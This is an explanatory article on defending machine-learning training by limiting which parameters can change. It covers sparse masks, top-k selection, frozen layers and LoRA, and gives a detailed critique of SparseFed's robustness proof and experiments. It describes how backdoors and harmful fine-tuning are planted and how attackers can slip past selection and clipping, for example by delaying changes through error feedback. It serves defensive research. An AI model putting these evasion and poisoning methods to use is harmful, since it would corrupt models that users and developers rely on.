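# Limiting which parameters can change during training as a defence for machine learning

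## What does it mean to limit which parameters training can change?

A machine-learning model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. To train a model, a program compares its outputs with the correct answers in a set of examples, works out how each parameter should change to reduce the difference, and adjusts it slightly. An attacker who wants the finished model to misbehave can corrupt the examples or the adjustments, but both attacks affect the model only through the changes training makes to its parameters.

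One family of defences lets training change only some of a model's parameters, or move them only in certain combinations, while keeping everything else fixed. The parameters or directions that can still change make up the update surface. Engineers built these techniques mostly to save memory and network traffic, and their use in security came later. Researchers have tried them as defences mainly in federated learning, where many devices train one model together, and in fine-tuning, where someone trains a finished model further for a particular job.

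### One training step, with and without a mask

Suppose a model has four parameters, made up of three weights and a constant. It multiplies each of three inputs by its own weight, then adds the products and the constant: prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b. The weights are 1, 2 and −1, and the constant is 1. A training example has inputs 2, 3 and 1, and its correct answer is 6. The model predicts 2 + 6 − 1 + 1 = 8, which is too high by 2.

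The gradient lists how fast the loss (here, half the squared error) grows as each parameter grows. For this model, each entry is the error times the matching input, or times 1 for the constant, which gives (4, 6, 2, 2). Gradient descent multiplies each entry by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the matching parameter. With a learning rate of 0.05, the parameters go from (1, 2, −1, 1) to (0.8, 1.7, −1.1, 0.9), and the prediction falls from 8 to 6.5.

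We can repeat the step with a mask, a list of zeros and ones that marks which parameters may change. With the mask (1, 1, 0, 0), the gradient becomes (4, 6, 0, 0), the new parameters are (0.8, 1.7, −1, 1), and the prediction falls to 6.7. Changing only half the parameters achieves most of the full step's reduction because the mask happens to cover the two largest gradient entries. The opposite mask, (0, 0, 1, 1), would lower the prediction only to 7.8.

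In symbols, write θ for the list of parameters, L for the loss, η for the learning rate and ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication. Then:

- ordinary step: θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)
- masked step: θ ← θ − η (m ⊙ ∇L(θ))

The mask limits which parameters a bad example can change, but it doesn't detect that the example is bad. If someone had altered the correct answer from 6 to 12, the masked step would have pushed the same two parameters up instead of down. Other defences let training change every parameter. Norm clipping scales down any update whose length exceeds a fixed limit, so it controls how far the parameters move. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of training examples that look harmful.

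### Sparse updates and sparse models

The word "sparse" causes confusion here because it can describe a model or an update. In a sparse model, many parameters equal zero, usually because an engineer has pruned it to make it smaller. A sparse update is a training step, or a whole training run, that changes few parameters. The masked step above was a sparse update, but the model stayed dense because all four parameters were non-zero afterwards.

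*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) defines update sparsity as 1 − ‖θ¹ − θ⁰‖₀ / n, where θ⁰ and θ¹ are the parameters before and after training, n is the number of parameters, and ‖·‖₀ counts the non-zero entries. The masked step has an update sparsity of one half. Papers differ on whether "sparsity" refers to the share of parameters that stay the same or the share that can change. An update sparsity of 95% in that paper means that 5% of the parameters changed, while a "mask sparsity" of 0.5% in *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks* (Sung, Nair and Raffel, 2021) means that 0.5% may change.

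Restricted training makes updates sparse. It involves pruning only when a defence adds it as an extra step. For example, at the end of federated training, *Lockdown* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) zeroes out the parameters that few participants were using.

A training update can be sparse, leaving most parameters unchanged, even when no restriction requires it. Mukherjee and colleagues compared published language models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own outputs. Between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters stayed the same to within a small numerical tolerance, although training was free to change all of them. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Sparsity of this kind gives no protection by itself, because different data might have changed the parameters that stayed the same.

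### The two settings and what goes wrong in them

In federated learning, each device computes an update on its own data and sends only the update to a server, which combines the updates from all the devices. The server therefore cannot inspect the training examples. *SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) adds that when the devices are thousands of phones, each may take part only once, so the server cannot learn over time which ones to trust. The phones also hold very different data, so an unusual update is weak evidence of an attack.

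*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines fine-tuning broadly, as any process that updates a model's parameters to adapt it to a task, including training for safety. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, where the customer uploads a dataset and the provider runs the training and returns a customised model.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates two ways of corrupting training: data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or modifies training examples, and model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters directly. In federated learning, model poisoning means sending the server a malicious update. Both can plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. *LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) describes the usual form, in which the attacker adds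 a trigger, such as a small visual pattern, to some training examples, and the finished model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Attack accuracy is the share of the attacker's target inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output.

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that weakens a language model's safety behaviour, such as its refusal to help with a crime. It needs no trigger. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) treats it as an attack on fine-tuning services, but it can also happen by accident, and a defence aimed only at malicious people would miss those cases. Nguyen and colleagues allow for users who include harmful examples unintentionally, and *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) opens with the observation that fine-tuning on maths problems can break a model's safety guardrails.

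### Four ways to choose the update surface

*The k largest entries in each round.* The server pools the participants' updates into one list u, keeps the k entries of largest magnitude and sets the rest to zero:

θ ← θ − λ · top_k(u)

where λ is the server's learning rate. SparseFed works this way, and its u also carries over whatever earlier rounds left unapplied. The choice of parameters follows the data, so it can differ every round. A model with 1,000 parameters and k = 10 could have had every parameter changed after 100 rounds, even though no single round touched more than 1% of them. Malicious updates also enter the pool before the selection happens, and so have some influence on which entries come out largest.

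*A fixed mask, possibly one per participant.* Participant i trains only inside its own mask:

θ ← θ − η (mᵢ ⊙ ∇fᵢ(θ))

where fᵢ is the loss on that participant's data. "Fixed" is a matter of degree. In Lockdown a mask holds for all the local steps within a round. Between rounds each participant drops some of the smallest weights from its mask and lets in parameters with large gradients. Sung and colleagues keep one mask for the whole run, in some cases for more than 100,000 steps. They fill it with the parameters that have the highest Fisher information, a measure of how strongly a small change in a parameter alters the model's output probabilities.

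Such a mask can be useful even if it lets very few parameters change. In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) used the same kind of measure to choose a mask before training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Training only 0.1% of the parameters gave about 85% of the improvement from full training. Unlike top-k selection, a mask that never changes also guarantees that every parameter outside it ends the run with exactly the value it started with.

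*Frozen layers or neurons.* The defender splits the parameters into a frozen group F and a trainable group T:

θ_F stays as it is; θ_T ← θ_T − η ∇_T L(θ)

where ∇_T is the gradient for the trainable group alone. The arithmetic is that of a mask with zeros over whole blocks, but the blocks come from a theory about what different parts of the network do. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) describes one such method, SPPFT, which freezes a band of middle layers that its developers identified as important for safety and trains the rest.

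*A low-rank or otherwise fixed subspace.* Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

with B of size d × r, A of size r × k, and r much smaller than d or k (a scaling factor is left out here). For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers in place of about 16.8 million. The correction BA can still alter every entry of W, so a LoRA update is usually dense. What LoRA limits is the number of independent directions in which the matrix can change. Sparsity and low rank are separate properties, and real updates can have one without the other: the reinforcement-learning updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured changed few entries but had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank.

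A stricter version fixes the directions themselves before training begins:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ is the starting point, P is a matrix that never changes, and training adjusts only the short list z. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) used random subspaces of this kind to find out how many directions a task needs, with no security purpose. The number can be very small for simple problems. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), networks confined to ten random directions reached the same final loss as unrestricted ones, only more slowly. LoRA is looser than this, because B and A both change during training and the available directions shift with them.

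### Two opposite policies

These four techniques are ways to restrict an update, but they don't determine the purpose of the restriction. The literature describes two policies for that purpose, and they work in almost opposite ways.

One policy, used by SparseFed and Lockdown, lets training change only the few parameters that matter most for learning from ordinary data. Defenders hope that an attacker would need to change other parameters, which are blocked. To choose which changes to allow, a defender needs a reasonable idea of what honest training looks like, and this usually requires most participants to be honest.

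The other policy, which SPPFT follows, freezes only the layers, neurons or directions that seem to carry safety behaviour and leaves the rest of the model trainable. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* calls a direction alignment-sensitive if moving the parameters along it degrades safety. The defender needs to identify correctly where safety behaviour is located, and that identification has to stay correct while the rest of the model changes. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) describes freezing as the most direct way to preserve safety through fine-tuning, though it makes the model adapt somewhat less well.

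The policies can disagree about the same parameter. If training on honest customers' data would change a weight a lot, and that weight also supports refusals, the permitting policy lets training change it and the forbidding policy freezes it. The permitting policy is meant to prevent new malicious behaviour, while the forbidding policy is meant to preserve existing good behaviour, so evidence that one works is only weak evidence that the other does. Plain LoRA follows neither policy. It trains few parameters to reduce the compute and memory that fine-tuning needs, and nothing in the method steers the updates towards honest tasks or away from safety behaviour.

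### Who has to obey the restriction

A restriction on training is a few lines in a training program, so its value depends on who runs the program.

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | Can the defender enforce a restriction? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of poisoned examples | Some of the training examples | Yes, the defender runs the training |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | The uploaded dataset | Yes, the provider runs the training |
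| Malicious participant in federated learning | Its own examples and usually the update it sends | Partly: on the server, but not reliably on the device |
| Publisher of a poisoned model or adapter | The whole process that produced it | Not over that process, only over later training |
| Holder of an open model's weights | The whole training process | No |

A fine-tuning service is the most favourable case for the defender. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the provider has "full control over the fine-tuning process" and that the customer controls only the data.

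Restrictions are harder to enforce in federated learning, where participants train on their own devices. Huang and colleagues distinguish weak attackers, who can alter only their own data, from medium ones, who can also rewrite the training on their own device, and strong ones, who can also see other participants' updates. Against weak attackers they suggest a trusted execution environment, which is protected hardware that makes the device run the prescribed program. Medium and strong attackers can ignore a mask applied on their own device. None of the three can interfere with how the server combines updates, however, so a restriction applied at that step still works. SparseFed makes its top-k selection on the server, so no participant can opt out of it. Lockdown's server multiplies each incoming update by the mask the participant sent with it, which limits a malicious participant to the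 parameters in that mask but still lets it choose them.

When an attacker publishes a harmful adapter (a small set of add-on weights, often made with LoRA), the training is over before the defender sees the file. Li and colleagues list this as a separate kind of attack, in which the attacker uploads the adapter to a sharing platform and waits for others to merge it into their models. The defender can inspect the file or decline to use it, but can't restrict training that has already finished.

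This defence cannot protect open-weight models, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can train them without the mask. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists undoing earlier safety fine-tuning as one way a malicious user can alter such a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that even where a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Developers who release weights would need the weights themselves to resist tampering, whatever training program someone later runs on them. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), current off-the-shelf safeguards of that sort typically fail across the range of changes a downstream user can make.

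## Why might fewer changeable parameters make an attack harder?

Even where a defender controls the training, a restriction helps only if it hurts the attacker more than everyone else. The usual reason to expect that comes from software security. SparseFed adds an argument about where honest gradients fall and tries to turn it into a theorem.

### The analogy with attack surface

In software engineering, a program's attack surface is the parts of it that an outsider can reach. Howard (2003), in *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, argued that developers can't predict which flaws attackers will find, but they can switch off less useful features by default, and nobody can attack a feature that isn't running. His group at Microsoft listed 17 kinds of exposed feature in Windows, such as open network sockets and enabled guest accounts, and weighted each from 0.1 to 1.0 by how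 serious a threat it posed. Windows 2000 scored 348.9, and a default installation of Windows Server 2003 scored 173.9.

Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing (2008), in *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of SAP Business Applications*, define the attack surface more exactly, as the methods, communication channels and stored data items that an attacker can use to send data into a system or get data out of it. They call a plain count of these resources misleading, and instead weigh the damage each one allows against the effort an attacker needs to gain access to it. They say a smaller surface makes flaws harder to exploit but doesn't mean the software has fewer of them. In one of their examples, versions 1.5 and 2.0 of the Firefox browser contained the same faulty code for handling an encryption protocol, but attacks on it failed against version 2.0 because its developers had reduced the attack surface.

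Freezing parameters is only loosely analogous to closing a network port. Closing a port makes the code behind it unreachable by that route, whereas poisoned data can still enter training when some parameters are frozen. The parameters that stay free can also often produce the same behaviour as the frozen ones.

The four-parameter model from the previous section shows this. It predicts 8 on the inputs 2, 3 and 1. Suppose an attacker wants it to predict 12. The attacker could add 2 to the first weight, 4/3 to the second, 4 to the third or 4 to the constant. Any one of these changes is enough, so the attack still works if the defender freezes any three of the four parameters.

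Having fewer free parameters does make an attack somewhat harder to hide. Adding 2 to the first weight also raises the prediction for the inputs 1, 1 and 1 by 2, and a defender might notice that in testing. If the first two weights are both free, the attacker can subtract 4 from one and add 4 to the other. The first prediction then rises by 4, and the prediction for 1, 1 and 1 doesn't change. In a linear model, each additional free parameter generally lets the attacker meet one more condition on the predictions. With 1,000 free parameters, the attacker could meet about 1,000 conditions, which may be plenty for a backdoor.

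A mask is therefore closer to taking administrator rights away from a program than to closing a port. The attacker still gets in, but can do less once in. How much less depends on which parameters are free. In the small model, changing the constant shifts every prediction, while changing the third weight matters only when the third input isn't zero. Counting the free parameters can therefore mislead, as counting can in software, where Howard warned that a developer could artificially improve a product's score by putting many functions behind a single entry point. Panda and colleagues also note, from earlier work, that attackers' updates can be far sparser than honest ones, so a small update surface may not hinder attackers much.

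### Where honest updates fall

SparseFed's case depends less on how many parameters can change than on how the server picks them. It assumes that honest training concentrates its changes in a few parameters. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) describes it as an established empirical finding that most of the ℓ2 norm of the combined honest gradient lies in a very small number of coordinates. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and a coordinate is the entry for one parameter. The paper gives no percentage. It uses the finding to build an attack that avoids those coordinates so that later training won't erase the backdoor.

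The premise is more useful if different participants favour the same coordinates. In *Sparsification Under Siege*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) checked this in a federated system where each device sends only its own k largest entries. For each pair of devices, they divided the number of coordinates that both sent by the number that at least one sent. They found significant overlap on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, even though the devices held different mixes of images.

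Suppose 100 devices take part in a round, two of them are malicious, and the server clips every update to a length of 5. The two attackers together can contribute a vector of length at most 2 × 5 / 100 = 0.1 to the average. If the 98 honest devices each put 0.5 on the same coordinate, they contribute 0.49 to its average. If at least k coordinates receive that much from honest devices, any other coordinate the attackers push on won't make the top k, and the server leaves that parameter unchanged for the round.

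This depends on clipping, because without it one attacker could multiply its update by 1,000 and fill every place in the top k. When Panda and colleagues removed the clipping, their simulated attack succeeded completely.

The argument also holds only if honest devices tend to push a coordinate in the same direction. If half of them push it up by 0.5 and half push it down by 0.5, their average is close to zero, and the attackers' 0.1 determines which way the coordinate moves. That could easily happen with phones, whose owners have very different data.

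SparseFed carries over unapplied updates, which is called error feedback, so selection can end up only delaying an attack. An attacker who gets 0.1 onto the same unpopular coordinate every round will have 0.5 stored there after five rounds, enough to be selected over the honest 0.49, unless honest updates push that coordinate back in the meantime.

Attackers may also change the popular parameters, but in a different direction from honest devices. Jin and colleagues compared the signs of different devices' changes, which was possible only where two devices had selected the same parameters. The signs showed little agreement between malicious and honest devices, so attackers were changing at least some of the parameters that honest devices changed. The attacks they tested aimed to ruin the whole model rather than plant a backdoor, so this is only weak evidence about more careful attackers.

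Jin and colleagues conclude that sparse updates make federated learning easier to attack, because sending only selected entries can hide malicious changes from defences that compare whole updates. But in their system, honest devices can't override a malicious device's choice of entries. The argument above applies only where the server selects entries after averaging the updates, as in SparseFed.

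### A limit on how far a poisoned model can drift

Panda and colleagues try to prove that sparse updates limit the damage over a whole training run. They consider two runs that start from the same model and use the same data, but only one is attacked. A certified radius is a number R that is at least as large as the distance between the two final models for every attack of a given strength. They credit this measure to *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The reasoning behind it is that two models with nearly the same parameters will probably give the same answers.

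Panda and colleagues chose this approach because they found the alternatives unsuited to thousands of phones. Some earlier defences limit how far an attacker can push the model in one round, but small differences can grow in later rounds. Others train many models on random groups of devices and combine their predictions by voting. Panda and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 or more devices, and 1% of them in each group, voting provides no guarantee once more than 0.5% of the devices are malicious.

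In their attack model, the attacker can add any vector ε to the combined update in each round, provided that its ℓ1 norm is at most ρ:

‖ε‖₁ ≤ ρ

The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Panda and colleagues use the term "additive error" for the error that the attacker adds directly.

Propagation error is what happens next. Once the attacker has moved the model, honest devices compute their gradients at the wrong place, and their updates change as well. To limit this effect, the theorems assume that training is coordinatewise Lipschitz with some constant c. For any two models θ and θ*, and every coordinate i of the update G,

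|G(θ*)[i] − G(θ)[i]| ≤ c · ‖θ* − θ‖₁

So if the models are a distance r apart, each entry of the honest update can differ by at most cr, and the whole update, with d parameters, by at most dcr. Panda and colleagues show that c = 1/4 works for a single-layer network with a standard classification loss and inputs between 0 and 1.

If the server changes every parameter, the distance after one more round is therefore at most

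r ← r(1 + λcd) + λρ

where λ is the learning rate. The first term includes the propagation error and the second is the new additive error.

If the server changes only k parameters per round, the honest run and the poisoned run each change k, and they may not choose the same ones. At most 2k coordinates can then differ because of that round's step, so w = min(d, 2k) replaces d. Selection has a price, though, because the update the server applies is no longer the update it received. Write γ for the largest ℓ1 difference between the two. It can occur in both runs, which gives

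r ← r(1 + λcw) + λ(ρ + 2γ)

For example, with λ = 0.1, c = 0.001, ρ = 1 and a starting distance of r = 0, an attacker would add 0.1 per round without propagation and reach a distance of 10 after 100 rounds. With propagation, 1,000 parameters and no selection, λcd is 0.1, so the existing distance also grows by 10% each round and the total reaches about 13,780. With k = 10, the existing distance grows by only 0.2% per round.

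| Setting | w | γ | Limit from the recursion | Limit from the printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 parameters change | 1,000 | 0 | 13,780 | 10,240 |
| Top 10, nothing lost by selection | 20 | 0 | 11 | 12 |
| Top 10, some loss | 20 | 5 | 122 | 134 |

The last column uses the formulas that Panda and colleagues state as their theorems. With Λ for the sum of the learning rates over all rounds, which is 10 here, they are:

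- Theorem 1, without selection: R = Λ(1 + dc)^Λ · ρ
- Theorem 2, with selection: R = Λ(1 + wc)^Λ · (ρ + 2γ)

In this example, selection does much more to slow the compounding than to limit what the attacker adds directly. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that selection raises their limit on a single round's error from ρ to ρ + 2γ, and that the benefit comes over the whole run. Here, the whole-run limit is lower with selection than without it until γ reaches about 620, where the two are equal.

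### Problems with the proof

The printed formula is meant to be a simpler and looser version of the recursion, so it should never give a smaller number. In the first row of the table, however, the formula gives 10,240 and the recursion gives 13,780.

Panda and colleagues published the paper at the AISTATS conference in 2022, and the error is in the preprint's proof. The last step replaces 1 + λwc with (1 + wc)^λ and cites Bernoulli's inequality to show that the second is at least as large. That is true when λ is 1 or more, but when λ is between 0 and 1 the inequality reverses, so (1 + x)^λ ≤ 1 + λx. With wc = 1 and λ = 0.1, (1 + wc)^λ is 1.072 and 1 + λwc is 1.1, and over 100 rounds the gap becomes large. In the paper's experiments, the learning rate λ peaked at 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and at 0.01 on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, so the step fails for the settings it was meant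 to cover.

A better argument can't rescue the formula, because some training runs exceed it. Take 1,000 parameters that all start at zero, with the loss

L(θ) = −(c/2)(θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ₁₀₀₀)²

Every entry of the gradient is −c times the sum of the parameters, which satisfies the Lipschitz condition. In honest training the parameters stay at zero, because the gradient there is zero. Suppose an attacker adds −1 to the first entry of the gradient in every round. The sum of the parameters becomes positive, and every later gradient increases it further. With c = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the poisoned model is 13,780 away from the honest one after 100 rounds, which is exactly the distance the recursion allows and well above the 10,240 in Theorem 1. The theorem covers this loss, although nobody would train a real model on it.

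The recursion itself survives, and there is an easy replacement for the formula. Since 1 + x is never more than eˣ, the limit

R = Λ · e^(wcΛ) · (ρ + 2γ)

holds at any learning rate. It gives about 220,000 for the unrestricted example and 12 for the top 10 with no loss, so fewer changed parameters still mean a lower limit. Panda and colleagues also provide a short program that applies the recursion directly and avoids the faulty step. As printed, however, it adds γ once per round where the proof adds it twice, which would turn the 122 in the table into 66.

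A less obvious problem is that the definition of ρ limits the attacker's ℓ1 norm, while the accompanying remark describes the same quantity as an ℓ2 norm, and clipping limits only the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ1 norm can be much larger. A vector with an ℓ2 norm of 1 spread evenly over d coordinates has an ℓ1 norm of √d, which is about 2,563 for the network of 6,568,640 parameters in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Panda and colleagues set ρ to the share of malicious devices times the clipping limit. With 2% malicious devices and a clipping limit of 5, ρ is 0.1, but the ℓ1 norm of the malicious contribution could be as large as 256.

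Selection can partly fix this. Only w coordinates change, so the relevant factor is √w rather than √d. For k = 1,000, √w is about 45, and the attacker's direct contribution is 4.5.

The formula also uses the average share of malicious devices, which a single round can exceed. In one of the paper's settings, 1% of 1,000 devices are malicious and 10 devices take part in each round. Most rounds have no attacker, but a round with one attacker has a malicious share of 10%, ten times what the formula assumes. A limit that holds in every round has to use the highest share possible in any round. The proof also leaves out momentum, a running average of past updates, which the experiments used and which can carry the effect of a malicious update into later rounds.

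### How much does selection lose?

The toy numbers treat γ as zero or small, and for top-k selection it may be neither. In their appendix, Panda and colleagues write ω for the share of the ℓ1 norm that selection discards and derive

γ = 2L√d · ω / (1 − ω)

where L is the clipping limit. Here they do include the √d that is missing from ρ. For their CIFAR-10 network with L = 5, γ is about 25,600 × ω/(1 − ω). If selection discards half of the ℓ1 norm, γ is about 25,600. Even at 1% it would be about 260.

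The concentration of honest gradients does not guarantee a small ω, because that finding is about the ℓ2 norm, and squaring gives large entries extra weight. For example, if an update has ten entries of 10 and 990 entries of 0.1, the ten large entries have 99.5% of its ℓ2 norm. But the absolute values of the large entries add up to 100 and those of the small ones add up to 99, so keeping only the top ten discards almost half of the ℓ1 norm. An update can therefore be very concentrated in ℓ2 and still have a large γ.

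Panda and colleagues assume that ω is known in advance, and their definition requires it to hold for every update, including malicious ones and whatever error feedback has stored. Without this assumption, top-k selection is only guaranteed to keep at least k/d of the ℓ1 norm, the share it would keep if every entry were the same size. For k = 1,000 in the CIFAR-10 network, the guaranteed γ would then be about 168 million.

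### The bound for a network of 6.6 million parameters

The CIFAR-10 runs lasted 2,400 rounds, with a learning rate that rose to 0.2 and fell again, so Λ is about 240. Panda and colleagues calculate c only for the single-layer network. If its value of 1/4 also held here, with k = 1,000, the printed formula would give a radius of around 10⁶⁵⁰. The recursion, which is the valid version, would give roughly 10³⁸⁰⁰ with selection and about 10¹²²⁰⁰ without it. Selection therefore shrinks the limit by a factor of more than 10⁸⁰⁰⁰, but the limit is still too large to be useful to a defender. For comparison, moving every parameter in the network by 1 would put the model only 6.6 million away from where it started.

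A much smaller c would help. If c were below about two in a million, compounding would multiply the distance by less than 3. Without selection, c would have to be about 3,300 times smaller for the same result. So selection does have a real advantage in theory, if c is in the right range. But the loss from selection would remain. Even with no compounding, discarding half of the ℓ1 norm leaves a limit of about 12 million, while the distances Panda and colleagues measured were in the tens of thousands.

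Networks with several layers may not have a usable c. For example, a network with two weights in a row predicts w₂w₁x. If the loss is half the squared error and x is 1, changing w₁ by 1 changes the gradient's entry for w₁ by w₂². That change is 1 when w₂ is 1 and 100 when w₂ is 10, so no single c works unless the weights stay within a fixed range, which nothing in the theorems ensures.

Panda and colleagues concede that their bound may not be tight, but they expect a method that lowers it to be more robust in practice, and they say the smaller distances they measured verify the theory. The measurements point in the predicted direction, but any result would have been below 10³⁸⁰⁰. Lowering the bound also doesn't show that the actual distance falls, and a small distance doesn't always mean a good defence, since a server that never updated the model would achieve a distance of zero. The paper's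 appendix also claims that SparseFed will keep its provable robustness against any attack. The recursion covers every attack within the limit ρ, but its bound is too large to rule out any model the attacker could want.

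## How well does SparseFed stop poisoned updates?

SparseFed's proved limit is too loose to protect a real network, so the evidence for using it comes from experiments. In the main simulations that Panda and colleagues published in 2021 and 2022, SparseFed cut attack accuracy from 100% to between 2% and 23% when 2% to 3% of the devices were malicious. Another group's new backdoor attack later achieved success rates above 80% against SparseFed, though with a much larger share of malicious devices.

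### The algorithm

Each round has seven steps:

1. *Local update.* The server picks n devices and sends them the current model θ. Each device trains on its own data and computes an update uᵢ.
2. *Clipping.* Any update longer than the limit L shrinks to length L: uᵢ ← uᵢ · min(1, L / ‖uᵢ‖₂).
3. *Averaging.* The server computes u = (u₁ + … + uₙ) / n.
4. *Momentum.* The server adds the average to a fading sum of earlier ones: R ← 0.9R + u.
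5. *Error feedback.* The server adds R to whatever it hasn't yet applied: W ← W + R.
6. *Selection.* The server takes the k largest entries of W, Δ = top_k(W), and resets those entries to zero in W and R.
7. *Application.* The server changes the model: θ ← θ − λΔ.

The paper gives two versions of the algorithm. In the main text, the server computes the momentum but never uses it. The steps above follow the appendix, where the server uses the momentum to update W.

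The clipping step comes from *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). It starts from a simpler rule, in which the server ignores any update longer than a threshold. It then assumes the attacker knows the threshold and always stays within it, which makes the rule equivalent to scaling long updates down.

The published algorithm has each device clip its own update, but a malicious device could skip that step, so the server has to enforce the clipping. This is easy if the server sees each update, but some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. For those systems, Panda and colleagues suggest that each device could send a proof that its update is short enough, without revealing the update. They estimate that a phone could produce the proof in under 30 seconds, but they outline the method only informally.

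### One round with ten devices

Suppose ten devices train a model with five parameters. The clipping limit is 1, k is 2, and the server has nothing stored from earlier rounds. Nine honest devices send the same update, and one attacker puts its whole update on the fifth parameter. The honest updates have length 0.78 and the attacker's has length 1, so clipping changes nothing.

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 | Parameter 4 | Parameter 5 |
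|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each honest update | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Attacker's update | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.1 |
| Applied | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stored in W | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.1 |

The server changes the first two parameters and leaves the fifth alone, but it stores the attacker's 0.1. If every device sends the same update each round and we ignore momentum, the stored value reaches 0.5 in the fifth round, and the server applies all of it at once, as in the earlier example of a delayed attack. The same thing happens in round 10. By then the fifth parameter has moved by 1.0 times the learning rate, the same distance as under plain averaging.

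This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Without momentum, the server has either applied everything it received or still holds it:

sum of all Δ = sum of all u − final W

Error feedback is meant to help honest training. The 0.045 on the fourth parameter is a small but steady signal that the server would never apply without W. With W, the server applies it in round 12. However, the algorithm does not distinguish that entry from the attacker's.

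The delay is longer when there are fewer attackers. If 2% of the devices were malicious, they would add 0.02 per round and need 25 rounds to overtake the second parameter. At 20%, they would need three rounds. The CIFAR-10 runs lasted 2,400 rounds, so a delay of 25 rounds wouldn't stop an attack by itself.

The delay can still help, even if honest updates don't cancel the stored amount. That amount may go out of date, because the attacker computed it for an earlier version of the model. The learning rate is also applied only when an entry is added to the model, so an entry that waits until the end of training, when the rate is close to zero, has little effect.

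### Why selection needs clipping

Without clipping, the attacker in the example could send 10 on both the third and the fifth parameters. Each would average 1.0, more than the 0.54 from the honest updates, so the attacker would take both places and the honest updates would go into storage. With a limit of 1, the same update shrinks to 0.71 on each parameter and adds only 0.07 to each average.

In one test on CIFAR-10, Panda and colleagues simulated 10,000 devices, 100 of them malicious. The attack succeeded completely when they removed the clipping, but selection stopped it when they used a clipping limit of 3.

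Clipping alone can work against a weak attack. In another CIFAR-10 test, with 100 malicious devices using a basic attack, attack accuracy was 100% with a clipping limit of 10, 13.6% with a limit of 5, and 1.4% with a limit of 1. The limit of 1 also lowered ordinary test accuracy to 69%. When 200 attackers colluded and fitted their updates to a limit of 5, attack accuracy reached 100%.

Attackers can also exploit the order of the steps in ordinary federated averaging, where each device multiplies its update by the learning rate before clipping. Late in training the rate is tiny, so honest updates are tiny too, but an attacker can still send an update of length 5. If the learning rate is 0.01 and honest gradients have length 5, honest updates have length 0.05. Two attackers among 100 devices can then contribute 0.1 to the average, while the 98 honest devices together contribute at most 0.049.

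Panda and colleagues close the loophole by making the clipping limit rise and fall with the learning rate. This also helped the rival defences, which they tested with clipping added. Attack accuracy against Bulyan, for example, fell from 100% to 81.8%. (The caption says this was on CIFAR-10, but the main results give the same 81.8% for CIFAR-100.)

### The main experiments

For CIFAR-10, each of the 10,000 devices held five images from a single class. The server picked 100 devices at random per round, and 200 devices in total were malicious, so a round had two attackers on average. The number of devices comes from the paper's appendix. One table lists 100,000, but the appendix must be correct, because CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, enough for 10,000 devices with five each.

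The attackers took 500 images from the test set, gave each a random wrong label, and tried to make the final model produce those labels. All the attackers in a round sent the same update. The experiments on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, had similar set-ups.

The FEMNIST test was closer to real federated learning. The data was handwriting from about 3,500 people, split across 35,000 simulated devices that each took part only once. A thousand attackers tried to make the model read every 7 as a 1. The network had 40 million parameters, compared with 6.6 million for CIFAR-10.

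| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | FashionMNIST | FEMNIST | Distance, CIFAR-10 | Distance, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 73,000 | 40,000 |
| Trimmed mean | 44.6% | 81.4% | 100% | training failed | 64,000 | 41,000 |
| Bulyan | 36.2% | 81.8% | 100% | training failed | 68,000 | 39,000 |
| SparseFed | 4.6% | 23% | 2.2% | 2.86% | 31,000 | 16,000 |

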